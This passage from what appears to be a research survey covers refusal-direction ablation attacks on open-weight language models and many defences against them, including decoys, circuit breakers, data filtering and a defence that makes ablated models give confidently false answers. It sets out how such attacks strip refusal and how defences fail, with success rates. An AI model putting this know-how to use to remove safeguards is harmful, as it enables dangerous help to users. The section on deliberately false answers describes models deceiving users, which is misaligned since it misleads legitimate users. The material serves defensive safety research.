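But Yu and colleagues also used 32 prompts in each set and report a large improvement on the same Llama model. Their results may differ because their attack was weaker. It succeeded 53.3 percent of the time on the original Llama, compared with 92.5 percent for the attack used by Xie and colleagues. The studies also used different prompts and judges. Neither paper shows whether ReFAT would survive the stronger attack.

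The two studies' results are closer for LAT, which did little against ablation in either. It lowered attack success on Llama 3 from 53.3 to 45.0 percent in one and from 92.5 to 91.0 percent in the other. Muhamed and colleagues, however, list LAT among the trained defences that preserve refusal under standard ablation. Training against the worst change a search can find evidently doesn't guarantee protection against ablation, perhaps because the search only covers changes up to a certain size, and removing the refusal component can be a large change.

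### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, attribute the refusal direction to short, repetitive refusals. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then gives an ethical reason. For example, the response to a request about faking an email's sender first explains what email spoofing is. They fine-tuned three models on these examples together with 5,711 ordinary instructions.

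| Model | Ordinary refusals, before and after ablation | Extended refusals, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The researchers re-estimated the refusal direction on each fine-tuned model, so an outdated direction can't explain the result. They chose the candidate that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70 percent of answers coherent. The result also fits Labunets's finding about varied openings, because an overview starts with different words for each topic.

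A bigger problem is that the researchers counted every answer the judge classified as safe as a refusal. If ablation removed the sentence that declines and left only the neutral overview, the judge could still call the answer safe. It could also call incoherent answers safe, and these made up about 11 percent of the ablated Llama's answers. A second classifier gave similar scores, between 89.3 and 94.6 percent, but it also judged safety rather than refusal. So the experiment is better evidence that the ablated models rarely gave harmful answers than that they still refused.

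The edit may also have used a direction estimated at the wrong token position. Researchers usually estimate it at the end of the prompt, but a model trained on extended refusals is about to write an overview at that point, and its decision to decline may affect the activations only later. If so, refusal could still depend on one direction that the estimate missed. *INSEP* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the method spreads refusal over token positions but is tested with the same estimate as before.

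Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the refusal signal has spread because ablation reduces the distance between harmful and harmless prompts less in the extended model. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the distance shrank by 37.8 percent in the ordinary model and 13.4 percent in the extended one. In Llama 2, the figures were about 26 and 18 percent, a modest difference given that the two models scored 20.7 and 92.7 percent after ablation. Most of the distance would also remain if the ablated direction missed the refusal signal.

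The study also lacks a comparison model fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals, which matters because more refusal training can help by itself. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, more refusal training cut attack success on Gemma from 92.8 to 44.2 percent. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used supervised replay, which left Llama 3 8B with very little dependence on the measured direction.

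Before ablation, the extended models lost about one percentage point on MMLU. Ablation lowered the Llama version's score by a further 4.6 points and the smaller Qwen version's by 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the ordinary models. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more entangled with other abilities, so removing it would damage them more. The way they chose directions could also contribute to the drop. When no candidate removes refusal cleanly, picking the one with the largest effect may favour candidates that damage the model. The researchers didn't test whether the extended models refuse more harmless requests.

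### Replacing the direction with an alias

The remaining defences try to spoil the attacker's estimate. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights without any fine-tuning. If a matrix outputs o, the simplest version of the edit changes the output to

o′ = o − (r · o) r + (r · o) a

The first two terms are ordinary directional ablation. The third adds the same amount of signal along a random vector a, called the alias. Truong then corrects the matrices in later layers so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to r.

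In the earlier example, the averages were (5, 5, 2) for harmful prompts and (3.2, 2.6, 2) for harmless ones, with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a = (0, 0, 0.5), the harmful average becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5.5) and the harmless one (0.8, −0.6, 4). The averages no longer differ along r, but they now differ by 1.5 in the third entry.

An attacker who recomputes the difference in means would find (0, 0, 1), the direction that now carries the signal, so a single alias offers no protection against a new estimate. The protection presumably comes from giving different matrices different aliases, so that no single direction covers them all.

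Truong did estimate the direction again after the edit, and removed one. The results are scores, where higher means more refusal, and not percentages.

| Model | Original, before and after ablation | With aliases, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 7.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 → −16.0 | 7.2 → −1.3 |

The original Llama kept more than half its score after ablation, so this attack was probably too weak to test the defence properly. On Gemma, the aliases prevented most of the drop, but Truong acknowledges that the attack still partly succeeded. The paper gives attack success rates of 1 percent for both models with aliases, but these seem to be from before ablation, because the original Gemma scores only 2 percent in the same column. It is unknown how often the ablated models gave harmful answers.

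Llama lost little ability, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 56.2 to 33.6 percent on GSM8K and from 74.1 to 69.3 percent on MMLU. Truong attributes the drop to Gemma's larger edit, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. The paper has no test of unnecessary refusals.

### Planting a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal direction in place and add a much larger signal beside it. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. Each of these neurons now measures the refusal component c of its input and writes a vector along u, a direction perpendicular to r. When c is large and positive, the amount it writes is roughly

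decoy = k c² u

where k is a constant. When c is negative, the neuron writes almost nothing. Squaring makes the decoy grow faster than the refusal signal. Suppose k = 1 and c is 4 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. The decoys are then 16 and 1, so the difference in means is 3 units along r and 15 along u. Its cosine with r is only about 0.2. Removing that direction from an activation that contains the refusal signal but no decoy would leave 96 percent of the signal.

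A small overlap with r can't fully explain why refusal survives, because it doesn't protect refusal when the decoy and the real signal rise and fall together. If the activation contains both signals, removing the estimated direction moves both the harmful average, (4, 16), and the harmless average, (1, 1), to about (0.77, −0.15). This closes the gap along r as well, just as both of Model B's signals disappeared in the earlier example.

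Besides relying on this geometry, DDO repeatedly simulates the attack on the current model while choosing the decoy directions, and penalises any change that ablation makes to the output. It also penalises changes to harmless answers and rewards openings such as "Sorry" over "Sure". Without that reward, the model could learn to begin by agreeing and refuse halfway through. DDO freezes all the original weights except those of the neurons it takes over, and one run takes about two minutes on a single processor.

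On Llama 3 8B, standard ablation succeeded 85 percent of the time before the defensive edit and 1.8 percent after it. After the edit, the rate was below 10 percent in all six model families that Muhamed and colleagues tried. An automated search for weight edits succeeded 88.7 percent of the time on the undefended model and 18 percent on the defended one.

The hardest test was an attack that repeatedly estimated a new direction with the earlier ones still removed, so that all the directions were removed together. Its success rate against DDO rose to 65 percent at worst, compared with 58 percent for the best trained defence. The model still wrote coherent answers, scoring at least 5.82 on MT-Bench, so the attack hadn't just broken it.

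More decoys could slow such an attacker, but their combined strength is limited, so each would have to be weaker. If the decoys' squared strengths must add up to 36, a developer can plant one decoy of strength 6 or four of strength 3. An attacker who removes the strongest direction each time gets past the single decoy in one step. The four weaker decoys would take four steps if the refusal signal is weaker than 3, but otherwise the attacker would find the refusal signal first.

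Aliases and decoys also offer no protection if an attacker has the model's original weights, because the attacker can ablate those weights instead. Developers would therefore have to apply these defences before the first release.

*INSEP* instead trains the model to reduce the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the difference in means, so that an attacker has less signal to find. *Fool's Gold* (2026) trains models to give false answers once someone has removed refusal, rather than trying to preserve refusal, but warns that some of these answers may be correct or unsafe.

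### Whether refusal spread out or moved

If a model still refuses after one ablation, training might have spread refusal over many directions, as Abu Shairah and colleagues propose. It might instead have moved refusal to a different layer or direction, where a single edit would still remove it.

Xie and colleagues' results contain signs of both a moved signal and a backup. At p = 0.3, Llama 3 resisted ablation of the old direction but not of a newly estimated one, and even at p = 0.5, Llama 2 remained partly vulnerable to ablation of a new estimate. A moved signal would produce this pattern. At p = 0.5, Llama 3 and Gemma also resisted ablation of the new direction, which is better evidence that training had built a real backup, though that backup could still be a single signal, like Model B's.

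The repeated attack by Muhamed and colleagues is also evidence against the idea that training spreads refusal very widely. Removing a handful of directions from the model with the best trained defence produced harmful answers to more than half the requests, which should not have happened if refusal had been distributed over hundreds of independent features. The result comes from one model, though, and doesn't show how many directions each kind of training creates.

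Removing new directions one at a time from each defended model would help to show whether refusal had only moved to a different direction or had spread across several. Refusal would collapse at the first good estimate if it had only moved, but decline gradually if it had spread. For extended refusals, a tester would also need to estimate the direction at the point in the response where the model declines.

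Aliases and decoys aren't designed to reorganise refusal, so the same test can't show how they have reorganised it. When a model with decoys still refuses after ablation, its refusal may depend on a single direction as before, and the attacker may have removed a different one.

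## Interventions that target harmful content instead of refusal

Longer refusals, aliases and decoys are all meant to keep a model refusing. A developer can instead assume that someone will remove refusal, and try to limit what the model gives them afterwards. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves it able to answer them. Keeping dangerous text out of the training data removes that ability. A filter outside the model leaves the model unchanged and blocks harmful text after the model writes it.

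Ablating the refusal direction should restore only the model's willingness to comply. A model that lacks the harmful knowledge should then behave like Model C in the earlier example, and an outside filter should keep working as long as someone runs it. Several defences fall between these cases. They leave the knowledge in the model but are designed to keep it out of the answer.

### Circuit breakers

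Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations change course when it starts to produce harmful text. They run the same text through the original model and the one in training, and compare the activations:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + b × |h_old − h_new| on harmless text

The first term reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For example, if the original activation for harmful text is (3, 4), training could move it to (4, −3), since their dot product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. Later layers then lose the signal they would have used to continue the answer, and the output often breaks down. The second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were.

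For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful training text, leaving only the answers. They also added refusals to the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing. The circuit breaker therefore learns to respond to a harmful answer even when no request comes before it. Ablating the refusal direction should leave the breaker working, unless it relies on that same direction to detect harmful text. If the breaker still works, the refusal rate would fall to almost nothing while the attack success rate stayed low.

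Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against an attack that edits the activation vectors associated with refusal. The attack succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on the original Llama 3 8B and 8.7 percent of the time on the version with circuit breakers. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 73.7 and 6.2 percent. Circuit breakers had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks, but they raised Llama's refusal rate on ordinary user requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent.

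Xie and colleagues' results are less reassuring. Ablating the original model's refusal direction defeated their circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 about half the time, although ablating a direction estimated from the circuit-breaker version itself almost never worked. One possible reason is that circuit breaking often makes activation vectors on harmful text much longer, as Zou and colleagues observed. If that already happens at the end of a harmful prompt, the new difference in means would mostly capture this disruption, and ablating it would leave refusal largely intact. Neither study tested this. Still, the original direction's success suggests that circuit breaking fails to stop many harmful answers once refusal is gone.

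A model with circuit breakers can also look unsafe to a judge that checks only for refusals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model against classifiers that detect harmfulness in its activations. In the selected models, at most 1 percent of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Other responses changed the subject, gave unusable instructions, or broke down into garbled text.

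There is good evidence that circuit breakers leave the ability to produce harmful content in place. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) optimised the vectors that enter the first layer and got harmful answers 100 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6 percent for a similar attack on Llama. This attack is much more flexible than ablation, so a model that fails against it might still withstand the removal of one direction. But the attack could not have recovered an ability the model had lost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, and fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly brought it back.

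### Reading activations instead of changing them

Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the model without changing it. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on the activations for each token of a response. If the probe flags any token as harmful, the system stops and shows a refusal message instead.

| Defence | Average attack success, Mistral 7B | Average attack success, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
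| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The averages cover unattacked requests and four kinds of attack. None of the attacks removed the refusal direction, and the attackers didn't know about the probe. Ablation should weaken a linear probe only to the extent that the refusal direction overlaps with the probe's direction, but an attacker who knew the probe's direction could remove that too. A filter applied only to the finished text doesn't depend on any direction in the model.

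But probes and filters help only if whoever hosts the model runs them, so the other defences are meant to build protection into the weights.

### Defences built against fine-tuning

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to destroy the information that a harmful answer would need. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, minimise

loss = error on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activations from random noise) − β × error on harmful text

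The last term has a minus sign, so training rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. Without the noise term, this protection did not survive the strongest fine-tuning attack on Llama-2 7B chat. After the attack, the average harmfulness score was 0.77 for a model trained without the noise term, 0.12 for one trained with it, and 0.73 for the undefended model. Apparently, a model can stop producing harmful text and still hold the information needed to relearn it quickly.

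If RepNoise removed that information, an ablated RepNoise model would resemble Model C. But Qi and colleagues broke the defence just by shuffling the attacker's training examples, which suggests that much of the information survives.

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, rehearses the attack instead. At each step it simulates some harmful fine-tuning, measures how the damaged model behaves, and adjusts the starting weights to make the result safer:

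loss = average over simulated attacks of [harmfulness after the attack] + λ × (change on harmless text)

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applies its method, TAR, both to restricting knowledge about weapons and to refusal training. When TAR protects refusal, the model still has the harmful knowledge, so ablating the refusal direction should expose it. Ablation should expose little if TAR has suppressed the knowledge itself.

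Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that after a simple refusal edit, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 85 percent of requests. The rate was 73 percent with a defence called SEAM and 26 percent with the refusal version of TAR.

SEAM shows most clearly why this should happen. It trains a model so that learning harmful answers damages everything else it can do. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step η against the gradient of the harmful loss, g_harm, which changes the loss on harmless text by about

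−η (g_harm · g_harmless)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposite directions. If these gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, each step of harmful training raises the harmless loss by 0.06, and the model gradually gets worse at harmless tasks. Ablation doesn't trigger this damage, because the attacker calculates a direction from the activations and removes it instead of following the gradient of the harmful loss. TAR's simulated attacks are also fine-tuning runs, and its objective doesn't require the model to refuse without the refusal direction.

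The result for TAR is harder to interpret because Kuo and colleagues report a success rate of 83 percent, rather than 26 percent, in another experiment on the same model and benchmark. TAR had also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU from 68.0 to 47.4 percent before any edit, so part of its apparent resistance may just reflect damage to the model. All these rates count the best result from many versions of the edit for each request. Kuo and colleagues report that RepNoise also remained vulnerable.

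Their own remedy simulates ablation during training and makes harmful text less probable in the ablated model. With this training, the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers after ablation fell from 99 to 65 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 93 to 49 percent on a small Gemma model. The Gemma model also began to refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

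Filtering needs no special objective. The developer trains the model to predict the next token as usual, on a collection that leaves out the dangerous documents:

loss = −sum of log P(next token), over documents that pass the filter

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out training documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list suspicious terms, then sent any document with at least two of them to a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

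On the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

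The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the missing material, whereas Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that keeping material out of training is much more durable than training a model to suppress it.

*Deep Ignorance* includes an activation edit other than refusal ablation. The researchers searched for changes to the activations in several layers that would make the models answer a set of biology questions correctly. Filtered models resisted the edit when they had to rate each answer separately, but it was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. If so, the result from separate ratings is the better measure of the models' knowledge,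 and it fits what one would expect of Model C.

These were base models with no refusal training, so they had no trained refusal to remove. A direct test would be to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same refusal training, ablate the refusal direction in both, and check whether only the unfiltered one then gives dangerous help.

Filtering does not protect a model when someone supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at this, but no combination of defences survived fine-tuning followed by supplying the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model the right document could also read it themselves. That limits the harm when the document is easy to understand, but a capable model might still help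 someone apply a document they could not use alone.

Filtering also works better for some harms than others. In the safety pretraining experiments, training only on safe text didn't make models more robust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that those experiments targeted tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests. A laboratory technique depends on specific facts from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. After ablation, a filtered model would probably be bad at explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous but still able to write a threatening letter.

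The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, which they expected to work better than filtering the subject out. It didn't clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and were too inconsistent to teach coherent false beliefs.

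### False answers after refusal is gone

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft takes a different approach to false information in *Fool's Gold*. The released model refuses harmful requests as before, but if someone ablates refusal, it gives confident answers with something important wrong, such as a quantity or the order of the steps. Training simulates the ablation and minimises

loss = −log P_ablated(false answer | harmful request) − log P(refusal | harmful request) + 2 × (change on harmless requests)

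The first term applies to the model with the refusal direction removed, and the other two apply to the unedited model. A further round of preference optimisation, also under simulated ablation, then trains the model to prefer false answers over usable ones. This defence takes effect only when the attack succeeds in removing refusal, unlike the defences that protect refusal itself.

A harmless version of the experiment shows that ablating the refusal direction can switch other learned behaviour on or off. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a meaningless marker in response to certain prompts. When training simulated the ablation, the marker appeared in 0.55 percent of the unedited model's responses and 99.98 percent of the ablated model's. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31 percent before ablation and 0.14 percent after.

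Seven of the eight models in the main experiment met the study's criteria. After ablation, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, according to a GPT-4.1 judge. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for ablated models without the defence. When Russinovich recalibrated the results against an expert's labels, the estimated gains fell to about half but remained positive.

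The defended models still give some correct answers, and an attacker can look for them by comparing many answers to the same request. This recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of tested prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5 percent on Qwen3.5-27B, so the defence mostly slows the attack on the larger model. Fine-tuning the defended Qwen3-14B on another model's hazardous answers also weakened the defence, reducing the share of flawed answers from 83 to 30 percent.

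Jailbreak prompts don't trigger the false answers, which is what Russinovich intended. Of the answers that jailbreaks got from the defended Qwen3-14B, 18.6 percent had a fatal flaw, close to the 20.0 percent for the original model. Successful jailbreaks also suppress the refusal direction in some models, so reducing the component along that direction with a prompt apparently doesn't put the model in the same state as removing it with an edit.

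### Whether it is acceptable to deceive the user

The main ethical objection to this defence is that it deceives legitimate users as well as attackers. A toxicologist might use an abliterated model because the original refuses reasonable questions, or download one without knowing how someone had altered it. In either case, the toxicologist could receive a confident but false answer about a dangerous substance.

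A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In an audit of answers from the ablated models, Russinovich found that 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. The developer's deliberate mistake could hurt someone who follows the procedure or stands nearby.

Some errors occur outside the intended subjects. Russinovich trained the models on chemical and biological hazards, but when he gave the ablated Qwen3-14B other kinds of harmful requests, 41 percent of its answers had fatal flaws, compared with 8 percent without the defence. Even before ablation, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to harmless questions about laboratory protocols about 5 percentage points more often than the original. This second effect is harder to justify, because it affects people who never tried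 to ablate the model. On average across the seven models tested, however, accuracy on those questions fell by only about one percentage point.

Russinovich proposes that developers disclose the defence in the model's documentation. The defence would still be of some use after disclosure, since an attacker who knows that many answers are false still has to find out which ones. But people copy and re-upload open models, and could easily leave out the warning. He has not released any of the defended models, and writes that safe deployment would need better checks on the false answers than the study provides.

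## Whether refusal is the right thing to measure

Most tests so far count refusals before and after an edit. This is reasonable because people can usually recognise a refusal, while deciding whether a set of chemical instructions would work takes an expert.

Researchers can also suppress refusal by removing a direction and cause it by adding that direction, which they can't do with anything as vague as "safety". Since the edit acts on refusal, the refusal rate shows whether the edit worked at all.

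The refusal rate also puts a limit on harm. If refusals contain nothing harmful, then

share of harmful answers ≤ 1 − refusal rate

A model that still refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests after ablation can give at most 5 harmful answers, whichever judge scores them. But a model that refuses only 5 might give 95 harmful answers or none, so a low refusal rate barely limits the number of harmful answers. Refusal is therefore a good measure only for defences that keep a model refusing.

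### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might refuse a request because it has recognised that the request is harmful. If one direction encoded both the recognition and the refusal, ablating it would make the model treat a request for bomb instructions like a request for a cake recipe. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent the two separately.

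Zhao and colleagues' argument depends on where in the prompt they measure activations. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the user's last word to mark where the reply should begin. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. The model can attend to the whole request at both positions. Most work on refusal uses only the last token of the template.

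Without the closing template tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2 7B, from 96.0 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 8B, and from 98.0 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2 7B. Apparently these models form part of the refusal while processing the template.

To find out what each position tracks, the researchers needed requests for which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money. For each activation h they computed

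s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

A positive s means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests.

| Request | s at the end of the request | s at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| Harmless, but refused | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |

So the earlier position mainly tracks harm and the later one mainly tracks refusal, although in Llama 2 the later pattern appeared only in the late layers. The harmful requests that the models answered came largely from a different benchmark than the ones they refused, and may have been milder. But that difference can't easily explain why the pattern reverses between two positions in the same prompts.

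Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position. In Llama 2, the resulting harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, compared with 100 percent for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models, so recognising harm doesn't always seem to be enough to make a model refuse.

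### A question that reverses the answers

Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals can't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a model that judged a request harmful had to give the affirmative answer.

| Edit | Answer for a harmless request | Answer for a harmful request |
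|---|---|---|
| None | No | Certainly |
| Towards harmfulness | Shifts to Certainly | Not the test of interest |
| Away from harmfulness | Not the test of interest | Shifts to No |
| Towards refusal | Stays at No | Not the test of interest |
| Away from refusal | Tends to shift to Certainly | Stays at Certainly |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing. Adding this direction normally causes refusals, but here it makes the model output "Certainly", which is hard to explain unless the edit changes how the model assesses the request.

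Zhao and colleagues also conclude that editing refusal leaves the model's judgement of harmfulness intact, but their evidence is weaker. Pushing activations away from refusal tends to make the model answer "Certainly" for harmless requests too, where that answer is wrong. So when the edited model answers "Certainly" for a harmful request, it may have kept its judgement, or the edit may just make agreeable words more likely. Wording the question so that "No" is the correct answer for harmful requests half the time would help distinguish these explanations.

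The experiment also subtracted the refusal direction instead of ablating it, and subtraction can push a component well below zero. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) comes closer to the ablation test. After the researchers ablated a refusal direction at one layer, the model's accuracy on 120 moral questions was 75 percent, about the same as before, but its refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. Because the edit did not suppress refusal, the experiment can't show what a model keeps once refusal is gone.

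Fine-tuning provides better evidence that a model can stop refusing and still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores at the end of the request hardly changed.

The two scores also distinguish between kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score often stayed high. Prompts that argued persuasively for the request sometimes lowered the harm score as well. Two jailbreaks with the same success rate can therefore have different effects inside the model.

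### Harm recognition as a filter

If a model still recognises harm after it has stopped refusing, a developer can use that recognition to block the request. Zhao and colleagues built a filter from the harm score and compared it with Llama Guard 3. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, their filter caught 75.0 percent and Llama Guard caught 17.8 percent. Llama Guard did better on jailbreak templates, catching 91.4 percent while their filter caught 53.5 percent.

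The filter did much worse on unfamiliar material. In eight categories of unsafe text collected by OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 20 to 51 percent of cases. Adding around 50 examples from the relevant category raised this to between 83 and 95 percent.

One reason may be that the harmfulness direction depends on the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal directions for the same categories averaged 0.89. Pushing activations away from the hate and violence direction made the model judge every test request in that category harmless. Pushing them away from the political campaigning direction did so for only 32 percent of the same requests. Testers therefore have to measure harm recognition separately for each kind of harm, which is less convenient than measuring refusal.

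### Splitting refusal into features

A single direction can mix several things that a model represents separately. Sparse autoencoders, which Joad and colleagues used to compare kinds of refusal, can take such mixtures apart. They approximate each activation as

h ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the v's are fixed directions called features, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. A request for a bomb might activate one feature for explosives and another for apologies. Researchers can then turn down one a, rebuild the activation and see how the answer changes.

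In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harm, they started with features close to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. They call the features that turned up in all seven searches (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) "refusal features" and the rest "harm features".

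One study tested whether harm features drive refusal features by suppressing the harm features and measuring how much the activation of the refusal features fell. For comparison, it also suppressed a random set of 100 times as many features.

| Effect of suppressing features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
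| Fall in probability of "I" as the first word, harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in probability of "I" as the first word, random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

This fits the account from Zhao and colleagues and adds the order of the steps. The model first detects something harmful, such as the word "bomb", which activates the features that lead to a refusal. Ablating the refusal direction would therefore interrupt the process after the model has detected the harm.

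The labels are less certain than the measurements. Yeo and colleagues call a feature a refusal feature because it appears for every kind of harm, but a feature that represented "this is illegal" would too. Their search also began near the refusal direction, which they acknowledge may have left out relevant features. It might not find a feature like Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction in Llama 2, which was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

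Successful jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal features by 73 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Llama, compared with plainly worded versions of the same requests. Failed jailbreaks weakened them by only 18 and 10 percent. Successful jailbreaks also weakened the harm features by 49 percent in Gemma but only 10 percent in Llama, so Llama seems to have detected the harm and answered anyway.

Some of what researchers measure as refusal may only be tone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits a refusal direction into features for hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produces the opening word, and the causal effect comes from that word. The paper compares declining to answer with answering wrongly, so the result may not hold for harmful requests. If it does, a refusal direction for harmful requests would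 also contain much that affects only tone.

### Models that decide while they reason

The models in most of these experiments begin their reply straight after the prompt. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and the choice between refusing and complying could arise at any point in that chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studies four such models. Two are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1.

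Each model generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. Holding the chain fixed cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in gpt-oss-20b. If the outcome had been settled before the reasoning began, holding the chain fixed wouldn't have made the answers more consistent.

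For some prompts, the first sentence of the DeepSeek Llama model's chain of thought determined whether it complied. When asked about identity theft, the model almost always complied (average score 0.98) if the chain began with a statement that it was trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime. It refused every time if the first sentence was instead that someone was asking how to commit the crime. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

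Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from the chain of thought and another from the end of the prompt, and ablated each in turn. The table gives refusal rates on 487 harmful and borderline prompts, counting any score below 0.4 as a refusal.

| Edit | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 7B | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 29.8% | 60.0% | 93.4% |
| Direction from the reasoning removed | 0.4% | 3.9% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
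| Direction from the prompt's end removed | 10.1% | 4.1% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

Both directions seem to work well by this count, and the reasoning direction has a clear advantage in the DeepSeek Llama model. But that model answered more than 60 percent of the prompts without any edit, so the table provides little evidence about how it responds to the requests it is most likely to refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. The DeepSeek Llama model's average score was 0.89 after they removed the direction taken from the reasoning and 0.29 after they removed the one taken from the end of the prompt. In the other three models, removing the prompt-end direction gave slightly higher scores, though with 24 prompts the differences could be noise. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.50 with the reasoning direction removed and 0.60 with the prompt-end direction removed,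 a much less complete collapse than its refusal rates suggest.

The averages can mislead as well. With the direction from the prompt's end removed, gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.56, which looks like partial resistance. But 39.9 percent of its attempts never reached a final answer, because the reasoning went round in loops or turned to gibberish, and each of these counted as 0. The attempts that finished therefore averaged

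0.56 / 0.60 ≈ 0.93

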